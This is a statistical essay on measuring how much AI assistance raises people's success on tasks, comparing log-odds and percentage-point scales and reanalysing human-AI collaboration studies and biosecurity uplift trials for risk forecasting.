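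A fixed positive b also can't explain cases where AI makes people perform worse. *Verified, not generated* (2026) recounts that the consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. The simplest fix is to let b vary by task and be negative where the AI is unreliable. If the AI lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the model still has no interaction between AI and skill.

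Comparing AI users only with each other doesn't show who gains more either. Anthropic found that sessions with its coding agent succeed more often when the user has more expertise in the subject. Because every session involved the AI, this finding doesn't show how much each user gained from it. In the table above, the expert with AI does better than the novice with AI on both tasks, even though the novice gains more points on the easy one.

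### Which differences are real interactions

*Interpretation of interaction*, a statistical review, calls an interaction "removable" if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. The percentage-point differences in the table are removable because they vanish on the log-odds scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. Skill and AI access presumably both affect success at most tasks, so the claim that "the effect of AI depends on skill" has little content unless it specifies the scale.

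Some patterns do hold on every scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that no transformation can remove an interaction in which a treatment helps one group on average and harms another. The earlier example based on the bowel study has this kind of interaction, since the AI raises the novice from 12% to 51% but lowers the specialist from 80% to 78%. A change of rank, in which novices with AI overtake experts with AI, also holds on every scale. So does a pure handoff, because two users with unequal chances alone have exactly equal chances with AI, and no rescaling can make equal chances unequal.

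Aguirre and colleagues found that, on their easiest attack chain, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5, which they read as a possible sign of skill-levelling. They may be right, but the additive model also predicts a larger percentage-point gain for novices on an easy enough task. Distinguishing the two explanations requires estimating the interaction between AI and skill in log-odds.

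Riedl and Weidmann found that AI roughly halves the value of solo ability. A unit of solo ability is worth 1.00 log-odds when people work alone, but only 0.24 to 0.77 log-odds (95% credible interval) when they work with AI. Because the interval excludes 1, their data show that AI narrows the gap between people of higher and lower ability on the log-odds scale as well as in percentage points.

Levelling of this size wouldn't guarantee that novices gain more percentage points than experts. If the AI in the table halved the value of solo skill, it would add 2.5 log-odds for the novice and 1.5 for the expert. On the hard task, the novice's chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 7.6%, a gain of about 7 points, and the expert's from 4.7% to 18%, a gain of more than 13.

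Log-odds are not inherently the correct scale, however. Suppose a task requires a sound plan and its successful execution, and the AI raises everyone's chance of a sound plan from 30% to 90%. If novices execute a sound plan successfully 30% of the time and experts 80%, the AI raises novices' overall success rate from 9% to 27% and experts' from 24% to 72%. Both rates triple, so there is no interaction in risk ratios. But the odds ratio is 3.7 for novices and 8.1 for experts, so the AI appears to amplify skill on the log-odds scale. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends a multiplicative scale for processes with sequential stages for this kind of reason.

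If an interaction is removable, some scale will always eliminate it for a single task. Data can refute additivity when there are many tasks of varying difficulty, because the same scale has to work for all of them. The log-odds scale is a good choice for that kind of work if b stays roughly constant from easy tasks to hard ones, but a model with separate stages may fit better if b changes with difficulty.

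### Fit in log-odds, report in probabilities

A risk assessor could reasonably object that the disagreement between measures doesn't matter, because harm depends on how many more attempts succeed, which percentage points measure directly and log-odds do not.

Epidemiologists make the same argument. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The risk ratio is 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. If the drug raised the second group's cure rate to only 9%, the risk ratio would be higher in the first group, but 100 doses would still cure more extra people in the second. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favours assessing interactions by differences in risk, partly because those differences matter for public health.

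On the hard task, AI access adds about 40 successes per 1,000 novice attempts and about 220 per 1,000 expert attempts. An assessor who looked only at the identical odds ratios would miss that AI access adds far more risk per expert attempt. The total added by each group also depends on how many attempts it makes. If there were more than about 5.5 novice attempts for every expert attempt, novices would account for most of the additional successes.

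The objection is a good reason to report probabilities, but log-odds are still the better scale for fitting the model. A gain in percentage points applies only to the group and task it was measured on. For example, adding the novice's 38-point gain on the easy task to the expert's 88% would predict a success rate of 126%. A model fitted in log-odds can't predict a rate above 100%, which *A Tutorial on Interaction* notes also makes logistic models easier to fit. A shift in log-odds may also carry over to other users and tasks. Some statisticians claim that ratio measures vary less between studies than differences do, though the tutorial cautions that this may only reflect differences in statistical power.

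In a simulated example from Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, percentage points and log-odds both matter to the same company. During a pandemic, it tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring reduces quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The effect is much larger on-site in percentage points, but larger for remote staff in log-odds. If the company wants to keep as many people as possible during the pandemic, it should mentor on-site staff. If it expects on-site quitting to fall to normal levels afterwards, log-odds are the better guide to where mentoring will help. They are also the better guide for a risk assessor who uses one trial to forecast results for different attackers or a different task.

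The procedure is to fit the model in log-odds, use it to calculate each kind of user's chance of success with and without AI, and take the difference. Riedl and Weidmann repeated this calculation for each set of parameter values drawn from their fitted model, so their results reflect uncertainty about ability, difficulty and the AI's benefit. They found average gains of 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 with GPT-4o.

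The conversion requires a good estimate of how often people succeed without AI. If the novice's solo chance on the hard task were 2% instead of 0.7%, the same AI would raise it to 13%, a gain of 11 points instead of 4. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, considers the baseline for novice ability one of the main benefits of the laboratory trial, because experts had disagreed about what that baseline was. METR argues that having it will make it easier to judge what a future gain of, say, 15 percentage points would mean for biosecurity.

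Researchers can leave the choice of measure open by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each skill tier, with and without AI, on every task. Anyone can then compute whichever measure they need. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that policymakers can't combine findings from studies that use different outcome measures, and publishing these counts would also help with that.

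## Skill at working with an AI as a separate human trait

If the same people did best alone and with an AI, a forecaster could describe an attacker by solo skill, θ, and leave out collaborative skill, κ. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether the two rankings differ, using the closest published model to what an uplift forecast would need. Their data support their conclusion that working with an AI draws on a distinct ability, but this ability probably overlaps with solo skill more than their main estimate suggests. Some of their evidence that human-AI pairs go beyond what the AI could supply also depends on how one scores the AI alone.

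### The people and the questions

The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard AI benchmark into a task for people with a chatbot. The set had 228 mathematics questions, from elementary to college level, and 84 each in physics and moral reasoning. Online workers earned $5 for taking part and 10 cents for each right answer. They answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was randomly chosen to be either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Workers were also randomly assigned either to go straight to the chatbot or to answer each of the nine questions alone first (the "answer-first" condition).

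Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting of the questions, so users had to put them in their own words. They also ran each AI model 50 times on every question without a user, so the data cover people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Riedl and Weidmann used 11,008 answers from 667 people.

### One ability or two

Their first model has one equation for each condition. In log-odds, for person i and question j, it reads:

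Alone: log-odds = θᵢ − dⱼ

With AI: log-odds = κᵢ − (dⱼ + γⱼ)

The first line is the Rasch model (the paper writes β for the difficulty d). In the second line, κᵢ replaces θᵢ, and γⱼ (gamma) lets each question become harder or easier when an AI is available. A physics question that the chatbot answers at once would have a negative γ. The person's gain in ability is κᵢ − θᵢ.

In this version κ includes the AI's average contribution as well as the person's skill at using it. A second version separates them by giving each AI model m a term of its own:

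With AI model m: log-odds = κᵢ + κₘ − (dⱼ + γⱼ)

The term κₘ is the same for everyone who used a given model. Because models were assigned at random, the difference between the two κₘ values estimates the causal effect of swapping one model for the other. The average gains are 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama in this version, compared with 29 and 23 in an earlier draft by Riedl and Weidmann. The raw accuracies that Chang and colleagues publish suggest somewhat smaller gains. For people who went straight to the chatbot, the gains are about 20 points with GPT-4o and 9 with Llama when weighted by the number of questions in each subject.

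To test whether their model needed two abilities per person, Riedl and Weidmann also fitted a model with only one. They compared how much probability each model gave to answers held back from the fitting. The two-ability model did better by 50.9 units on a logarithmic scale, about five times the standard error.

The size of the difference between the two abilities is less certain. The main estimate of the correlation between solo skill (θ) and collaborative skill (κ) is 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.54. Taken at face value, this means solo skill accounts for only about 12% of the variation in collaborative skill. But three questions give only a rough measure of a person's solo skill, and the typical standard error of θ, 0.91, is larger than its standard deviation across people, 0.85. The fitting method should allow for this noise, yet the correlation rises to 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79)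 among people who answered six questions alone, and it is 0.58 in a version that models the two rounds of solo work separately.

Two measurements of the same skill may not correlate perfectly. Among people who answered two rounds of questions alone, the estimated correlation between their solo ability in each round is 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), after correction for noise. The correlation of 0.64 between working alone and working with an AI is not very far below that, and the intervals overlap. However, the people with extra solo questions appear to come from the answer-first condition. Someone who has just committed to an answer may stick to it after the chat, which would make their results with AI resemble their results alone. I would guess that the true correlation is nearer 0.6 than 0.34. That leaves room for a second trait, but a forecaster could still infer a good deal about κ from θ alone.

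The spread in ability is also smaller with AI. Riedl and Weidmann say that AI compresses the gap between users by 59%. That figure is the fall in variance, from 1.39 alone to 0.58 with AI. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as ability, falls by about 35%.

One can see where the compression comes from without fitting a model. In the answer-first condition, users corrected 54% of their wrong answers after talking to the AI and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If these rates were the same for everyone, someone who is right 30% of the time alone would be right 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 65% of the time with AI, and someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 83%. Weaker users gain more because they have more wrong answers to correct. In log-odds, the gap between these two people shrinks to 0.43 of its original size, close to the 0.46 that Riedl and Weidmann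 get from their fullest model.

### Putting the AI's own ability into the equation

That model uses all three parts of the data at once:

Person alone: log-odds = c + θᵢ − dⱼ

AI alone: log-odds = cₘ + ηⱼₘ

Together: log-odds = c′ₘ + b₁θᵢ + b₀κ⊥ᵢ + b₂ηⱼₘ − b₄dⱼ + vⱼ + b₃θᵢηⱼₘ + b₅κ⊥ᵢηⱼₘ + b₇θᵢdⱼ + b₈κ⊥ᵢdⱼ

The three kinds of c are intercepts, which set the average level of success in each condition. Model ability, ηⱼₘ, is how well AI model m does on question j, relative to that model's average. κ⊥ ("kappa-perp") is the part of collaborative skill that solo skill doesn't predict. Its standard deviation is 1 by definition, so someone with κ⊥ = 1 is one standard deviation better with AI than their solo skill predicts. The term vⱼ covers anything else that makes a question easier or harder for pairs.

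| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | Value of a unit of solo skill when working with AI | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.77) |
| b₀ | Value of a unit of κ⊥ | 0.65 (0.43 to 0.83) |
| b₂ | How far the AI's own ability carries over to the pair | |
| b₄ | How far difficulty for people carries over to the pair | |
| b₃ | Whether solo skill counts for more where the AI is strong | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
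| b₅ | Whether κ⊥ counts for more where the AI is strong | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| b₇ | Whether solo skill counts for more on questions people find hard | −0.15 (−0.40 to 0.06) |
| b₈ | Whether κ⊥ counts for more on questions people find hard | 0.21 (−0.07 to 0.51) |

The first two equations are needed to identify the coefficients in the third. With only the pairs' results, one could mix the two human traits together, adjust the question traits to compensate, and get the same predictions, so the individual coefficients would be meaningless. The answers people gave alone determine θ and d, because that equation contains only those traits and an intercept. The 50 solo runs per question determine η in the same way. The pairs' results then have to determine only the b coefficients, the remaining intercepts, κ⊥ and v.

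The estimate for b₁ corresponds to the halving of solo skill's value mentioned earlier. Since b₃ is almost zero, solo skill is worth about the same whether a question is easy or hard for the AI. Collaborative skill is worth slightly more where the AI is strong. The effect per unit of η is small, but η has a standard deviation of 7.0 log-odds across questions for GPT-4o, so a question one standard deviation easier for GPT-4o adds about 0.5 to the value of κ⊥. I would treat that figure as rough. Fifty runs can't distinguish an AI that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.99% of the time, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2, so much of the spread in η depends on the model's assumptions about extreme questions. Adding the four interaction terms improved predictions of unseen answers by only about 1.2 standard errors, although a joint test of the four was significant (p = 0.01).

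The equation can't yet use a new model's benchmark results to forecast uplift for its users. Benchmark runs would provide the model's η for every question without any human subjects, but not c′ₘ, the intercept for pairs that use model m. Two AI models are too few to show how that intercept changes as models improve.

### A worked comparison

The equation is still useful for comparing two people who use the same model on the same question, because the intercept and the terms in b₂, b₄ and v are the same for both. One example compares a strong solver who is poor at working with AI (θ = 1, κ⊥ = −1) with a weak solver who is good at it (θ = −1, κ⊥ = 1). The example assumes a question of average difficulty for people and for GPT-4o, so d and η are zero. It also assumes that an average person has a 55% chance of answering the question correctly alone and a 78% chance with GPT-4o, which are close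 to the averages in the data.

Working alone, the average person has log-odds of 0.20, the strong solver 1.20 (77%), and the weak solver −0.80 (31%). With GPT-4o, the average person has log-odds of 1.27. The strong solver's are 0.19 lower (0.46 × 1 + 0.65 × (−1) = −0.19), at 1.08 (75%), and the weak solver's are 0.19 higher, at 1.46 (81%).

Now suppose a question is one standard deviation easier for GPT-4o, so η = 7, and the average person reaches 90% on it with GPT-4o. The b₅ term adds 0.07 × 7 = 0.49 to the value of κ⊥, while b₃ adds nothing to the value of θ. The strong solver is now 0.68 below the average person, and the weak solver is 0.68 above.

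| | Strong solver, poor with AI | Weak solver, good with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, average question | 77% | 31% |
| With GPT-4o, average question | 75% | 81% |
| With GPT-4o, question easy for GPT-4o | 82% | 95% |

A trial that recruited people by solo skill would put these two in different tiers, with the first expected to be more dangerous. With AI, the order reverses, though on the average question this is likely rather than certain, because it depends on b₀ being larger than b₁ and their intervals overlap. People whose solo skill and skill with AI differ this much are also uncommon. The strong solver seems to lose two points by using the AI, but Riedl and Weidmann found no one in their data whose expected gain was clearly negative.

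### How one scores the AI alone

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o alone got 71% of the questions right and Llama 39%, but this 32-point gap shrank to about 6 points when each model worked with a person. They infer that leaderboards greatly overstate how much a model's raw ability adds to a team's performance. If this held for harmful tasks, a much stronger model would add only slightly more uplift than a weak one.

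Those two scores match a test in which the AI had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any working. Chang and colleagues also ran a "free-text" test, in which the model received the question and its answer options and could reply in any form. Llama does much better on this test, rising from 43% to 88% on elementary mathematics. Weighted by the number of questions, GPT-4o gets about 87% right in free text and Llama about 64%. Chang and colleagues, who average the subjects equally, put the gap at 25 points. The gap shrinks to 9 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for the answer-first group.

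So the gap does narrow, but partly because GPT-4o did worse with people than alone. Pairs that used GPT-4o from the start got about 78% right, 9 points below GPT-4o alone in free text. GPT-4o alone beat the pairs in mathematics and physics, and the pairs were slightly ahead only in moral reasoning. Pairs with Llama scored about 69%, 5 points above Llama alone, but nearly all of that lead came from moral reasoning, where people alone did much better than Llama.

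The choice of test also weakens the earlier evidence that users improve even on questions the AI can't solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann sorted questions by the letter-only scores, under which Llama fails most of them. But Llama gets nearly two thirds right when it can explain itself, as it could in the chats, so it may have told users the right answer to many of the "unsolvable" questions. Riedl and Weidmann's fullest model avoids this problem by using the free-text runs, so it gives better evidence of a gain from working together, though the gain is smaller. It estimates that, on questions the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, pairs beat the better of the two by 4.6 points (0.9 to 8.1).

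### What the skill consists of

Much of the skill seems to lie in getting the AI to produce a right answer. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which a user working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone answered correctly every time. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve the problem. Only 34% of all conversations in the study followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the AI answers, and the user submits that answer.

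Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people who collaborate well with an AI have a better theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. They had a language model rate each user's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of this ability, such as filling a gap in the AI's knowledge or pointing out its mistake. Users with higher ratings tended to perform better with the AI. The relationship between ratings and solo performance was weaker and could have been zero. The AI's replies also tended to be better when a user's prompts showed more signs of theory of mind than usual for that user.

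The connection is fairly weak, however. The ratings correlate at 0.22 with κ⊥, so they account for about 5% of its variation. Greetings and thanks also raise the ratings, although the result was stronger on a narrower scale that counted only reasoning about mental states. A more basic problem is that the ratings come from the prompts themselves, and a complete, well-aimed prompt would get a better reply whether or not its writer had thought about the AI's knowledge. Controls for length, spelling and readability only partly address this, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

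### Deference when the user can't reply

The older dataset of fixed recommendations comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer and its confidence, sometimes with an explanation. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to leave room for each to correct the other. On all three tasks, the pairs were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't increase that advantage, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

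Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed results from 1,621 of these people and split the questions by whether the AI was right:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Effect of advice when AI right | Effect when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 88% | 84% | 91% | +6 points | −11 points |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | +11 points | −13 points |
| LSAT questions | 58% | 65% | 69% | +25 points | −14 points |

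The pairs did better than people working alone only because the AI was right more often than wrong. If people kept responding to advice in the same way, this gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 63% on book reviews or about 37% on the LSAT questions. The pairs' advantage over both of their members may also not extend to other LSAT questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 questions as a sample from a larger pool, the advantage was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

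They then estimated two traits for each person who received advice:

log-odds = question and condition terms + ζᵢ + sⱼτᵢ

Here sⱼ is +1 if the AI is right on question j and −1 if it is wrong. The trait ζ (zeta) is judgment, which helps on every question, and τ (tau) is deference, which helps when the AI is right and hurts by the same amount when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, people differed almost as much in deference (standard deviation 0.73) as in judgment (0.77).

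Whether deference helps depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, someone one standard deviation more deferential than average gains 0.73 log-odds on 65% of questions and loses 0.73 on the other 35%, a net gain of 0.22 per question. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the same person loses 0.15 per question. If κ is measured with a single, reliable AI model, deferential users will therefore get a higher κ. A user who looks like an excellent collaborator on school physics could then do badly on a task where the same model is often confidently wrong.

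The earlier contrast, in which fixed advice hurt people wherever the AI was wrong but conversation still helped them, does not compare identical situations. Bansal and colleagues' participants saw a wrong answer on those questions, whereas in the chats, an AI that usually failed a question could still get it right. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that the AI got right less than 10% of the time in free text but that the pair answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations, the AI had given the user the right answer. The user's wording may have helped the AI find it, which would count as collaboration, but such cases don't show that users can resist wrong advice.

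### From quiz questions to attackers

None of these coefficients should be used directly in a forecast for a biological or cyber attack. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. A session of 13 questions took about 25 minutes, while participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worked for eight weeks. A κ from one short session may therefore understate what a practised user can do. The ban on copying and pasting probably lowered users' results too, because an attacker with a written question could paste it in and get something close to the free-text result. However, longer tasks may not come as a written question, and novices can do worse than the AI alone in biology too.

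The data don't cover two parts of an attacker's work, getting around refusals and doing hands-on laboratory work. A model with safeguards may refuse to help with a weapon, but the chatbots had no reason to refuse a question about physics. Getting around a refusal may take a different skill from explaining a mathematics problem, and κ as measured here provides no information about it. The task also ended when the user picked an answer, so it involved no hands-on work.

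Each person used only one AI model, so a high κ could also reflect the match between that person and that model rather than a trait of the person. Separating the two would require each person to work with several models. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) gives some reason to expect that the match matters. It describes an experiment in which pairs made display ads. The researchers randomly varied the personality traits in the AI's prompt and compared the effects across partners with different personalities.

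There is little other evidence for a separate skill at using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared users by their knowledge of the subject and by their AI literacy. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between groups, and AI literacy drove that difference. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance.

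### Do agents still need a skilled partner?

The chatbots in these experiments replied to one message at a time. An agent can edit files, run programs and correct its own errors, which leaves the user fewer chances to help or hinder it. If an agent could complete a whole task from a one-line request, the result would be a handoff, with b₀ and b₁ both zero, and a model of attackers could omit κ and θ.

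An experiment with 54 computer science students comes close to this for solo skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), students built a small web game with either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. Scores on an earlier programming quiz predicted how well the game worked for students with the chatbot, but not for students with the agent, nearly all of whom did well. The quiz did predict how well students in both groups understood their own code. The agent group's game results may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since a harder game could have separated those students by skill. The quiz measured programming knowledge, not skill at working with AI, so the experiment bears on b₁ more than on b₀.

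The user mattered more on a task where a bad result looks like a good one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent would invent that label from some of the columns and then predict it from the same columns, which produced high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 people who submitted a trained model, 11 made this mistake. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses, which seems appropriate for a sample of 20.

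The experts' knowledge of data science, which counts as solo skill, was mainly what protected them. As agents take over more of the work, the question-wording part of κ may lose value, while θ keeps some of its value because it includes the ability to recognise a bad result. That ability would matter less where the task reveals failure, as when a program doesn't run.

People who use agents in their own work still steer them a lot. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that the most common type of user in real coding sessions is an "expert nitpicker" who keeps correcting the agent. That holds even for "vibe coding", where the agent writes the code. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations and found that those about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about throwaway ones. Neither result shows that steering improves the outcome.

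Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Principal Trait Analysis*. They fitted an IRT-type model to 2,774 coding-agent sessions, with ability depending on the user's behaviour and difficulty on the features of the task. Developers' past success explained about 6% of the variation in how well a session went, and adding ten behavioural traits raised this to about 10%. They caution that these traits may not be skills in the usual sense, because they did not clearly improve over time or generalise from one setting to another. This is some evidence against treating κ as a stable trait for users of agents. But developers chose their own tasks, so a skilled user who took on harder work could look no better than a beginner unless the model accounted well for difficulty.

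Because b₅ is positive, Riedl and Weidmann expect the opposite trend, with stronger models making collaborative skill more valuable. That coefficient compares easier and harder questions for the same AI, so applying it to new models is an extrapolation. Even if the extrapolation holds in log-odds, the difference in success rates can shrink. In the worked comparison, someone with average solo skill and κ⊥ = 1 does 9 percentage points better on the average question than the average person, who reaches 78%. On the question that GPT-4o finds easy, the advantage falls to 7 points, although κ⊥ has a larger effect on the log-odds there. If the average person were already at 99%, the advantage would be less than one point. For current agents, a forecaster could try values of b₀ from zero, as in a handoff, to the 0.65 estimated for chatbots, and check whether the forecast changes materially.

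## Fitting the biology trials

Converting the published results of the biology trials to log-odds gives rough values for several terms of a joint response model. The trials provide much less evidence about how an expert's gain from an AI compares with a novice's, which a forecaster needs to know to compare attackers. As late as September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) stated only that uplift may depend on users' baseline expertise, and it described the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. Most of the log-odds values and predictions here are new calculations from published averages, so they are cruder than estimates fitted to individual answers.

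### Questions and coding tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues divided their tasks between two groups of novices. Ten people, most with backgrounds in fields such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions from six benchmarks over two months. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some Python experience, worked on two coding benchmarks, usually one task each. The time limit was an hour and a half for most written questions and 13 hours for the longest coding task.

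The headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, but this figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. The gain in log-odds is 1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.93.

That average covers tasks on which the AI helped enormously and one on which it didn't help at all:

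| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting virology experiments) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 1.96 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical problems in working with pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 1.80 |
| One coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 2.86 |
| Long-Form Virology (a multi-step design task) | 58.2% | 53.4% | −0.20 |

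The last two rows are rougher than the others because they convert average scores instead of the share of correct answers, but a single value of b, the AI's contribution to the log-odds of success, clearly doesn't fit all biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI made no difference on Long-Form Virology because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, much of the AI's value on such tasks comes from finding the relevant literature, and b should be smaller for attackers who already have it.

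Experts without AI scored 22.2% on the virology test, 1.67 log-odds above novices without AI. Access to AI therefore helped novices slightly more (1.96) than an expert's training would have (1.67). On the pathogen test, where experts scored 31.0%, the gain was 1.80 from AI and 1.35 from expertise. Expertise helped more than AI on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques. Experts without AI scored 32.5% on it and novices with AI scored 25.3%, a difference of 0.35 log-odds.

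These comparisons probably overstate how much AI helps relative to expertise, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to 90. Novices without AI improved little as their sessions went on, so extra time alone may not help a beginner much, but it would presumably help an expert more. If more time had raised the experts' virology score above 27.7%, expertise would have helped more than AI on that test too.

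The samples are also small. The virology test had 60 questions with two participants each. If the participants split evenly between conditions, each condition had about 60 answers, so the 5.1% for novices without AI represents about three right answers. The AI's gain would be 2.4 log-odds with two right answers and 1.7 with four.

Some of those three answers may have been lucky guesses. Each question listed between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer was correct only if it included all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 3% with five. The Rasch formula doesn't account for guessing, so it treats lucky answers as skill. It therefore overstates novices' ability and understates how much both AI and expertise add.

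Averaging over questions of different difficulty also makes gains look smaller. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard task, an AI that adds 2 log-odds on each task raises the novice's average from 25% to 46%. The gain calculated from those averages is 0.94 log-odds, less than half the true value. The comparison between the gains from AI and from expertise should be distorted less, because averaging shrinks both.

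### Predicting the missing group

No expert in this study used AI, so the score for experts with AI has to be estimated with the rules for combining a person and an AI, which give widely different results. The table shows their estimates for the pathogen test, on which the AI models alone averaged 41.1%.

| Rule | Novice with AI | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 41% | 41% |
| Advice taken at the rates from the bowel study | 37% | 46% |
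| Interaction, with solo skill keeping 46% of its value | 41% (fitted) | 57% |
| Either suffices | 47% | 59% |
| Additive | 41% (fitted) | 73% |
| Observed | 41% | no data |

The additive and interaction rules use the novices' score to set b, so they can't be tested against that score. Handoff uses only the AI's score, but its prediction almost exactly matches the novices' score. "Either suffices" predicts a score about six points too high.

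Other benchmarks fit handoff less well. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, novices with AI scored 42% and the best model alone scored 61%. The novices seem to have lost points by using weaker models or by overruling good answers. About 81% of participants with AI asked it for a direct answer at least once, and 83% checked its output at least once. Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better.

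On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI outscored the best model 28% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with an AI adds something on open-ended questions. But there were only 18 questions, so the lead is little more than one right answer. A few participants had also found some of the questions posted in full online.

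Handoff closely matched the novices' results on the pathogen test, but it may not fit experts as well. A novice who can't judge an answer has little choice but to accept it, while an expert may catch some of the AI's mistakes. Still, the additive figure of 73% looks too high. Experts would have to beat the AI alone by 32 points to reach it, and the pooled experiments described earlier found that people paired with a stronger AI usually did worse than the AI. A score between 41% and 60% seems more likely, but that range includes both a handoff, in which expertise adds nothing, and a substantial advantage for experts.

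The choice of rule also determines how to update the forecast for a newer model. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored 57% alone on the virology test, according to its system card (the safety report Anthropic published with it). Under a pure handoff, a novice with this model would also score 57%, twice what novices scored with mid-2025 models. The additive rule can't be used to forecast the novice's score until someone measures how b changes as models improve.

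### Laboratory work

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested models from the same few months as those in the computer-based study, but its participants gained much less from them than participants in that study did. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

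The counts for some of the individual tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues publish:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 0.85 | −0.20 |
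| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 1.58 | 0.50 |

None of these differences is statistically significant in the full sample. The average gain is about 0.33 log-odds, less than a quarter of the 1.43 on computer tasks. The gains vary across the five tasks by no more than chance would produce if b were the same for all of them.

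The clearest effect is on cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. The difference is significant on the trial's one-sided test. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

The result for the full sequence is too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

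To get more from the data, they pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical logistic regression. In the notation of IRT, their model amounts to

log-odds = θᵢ − dⱼ + bⱼ × AIᵢ

where AIᵢ is 1 for someone in the AI group and 0 for everyone else. Without the last term, this is the Rasch model. The last term adds a separate AI benefit for each task. "Hierarchical" means that the model treats the difficulties and benefits of the five tasks as draws from common distributions, so a task with few successes borrows information from the others.

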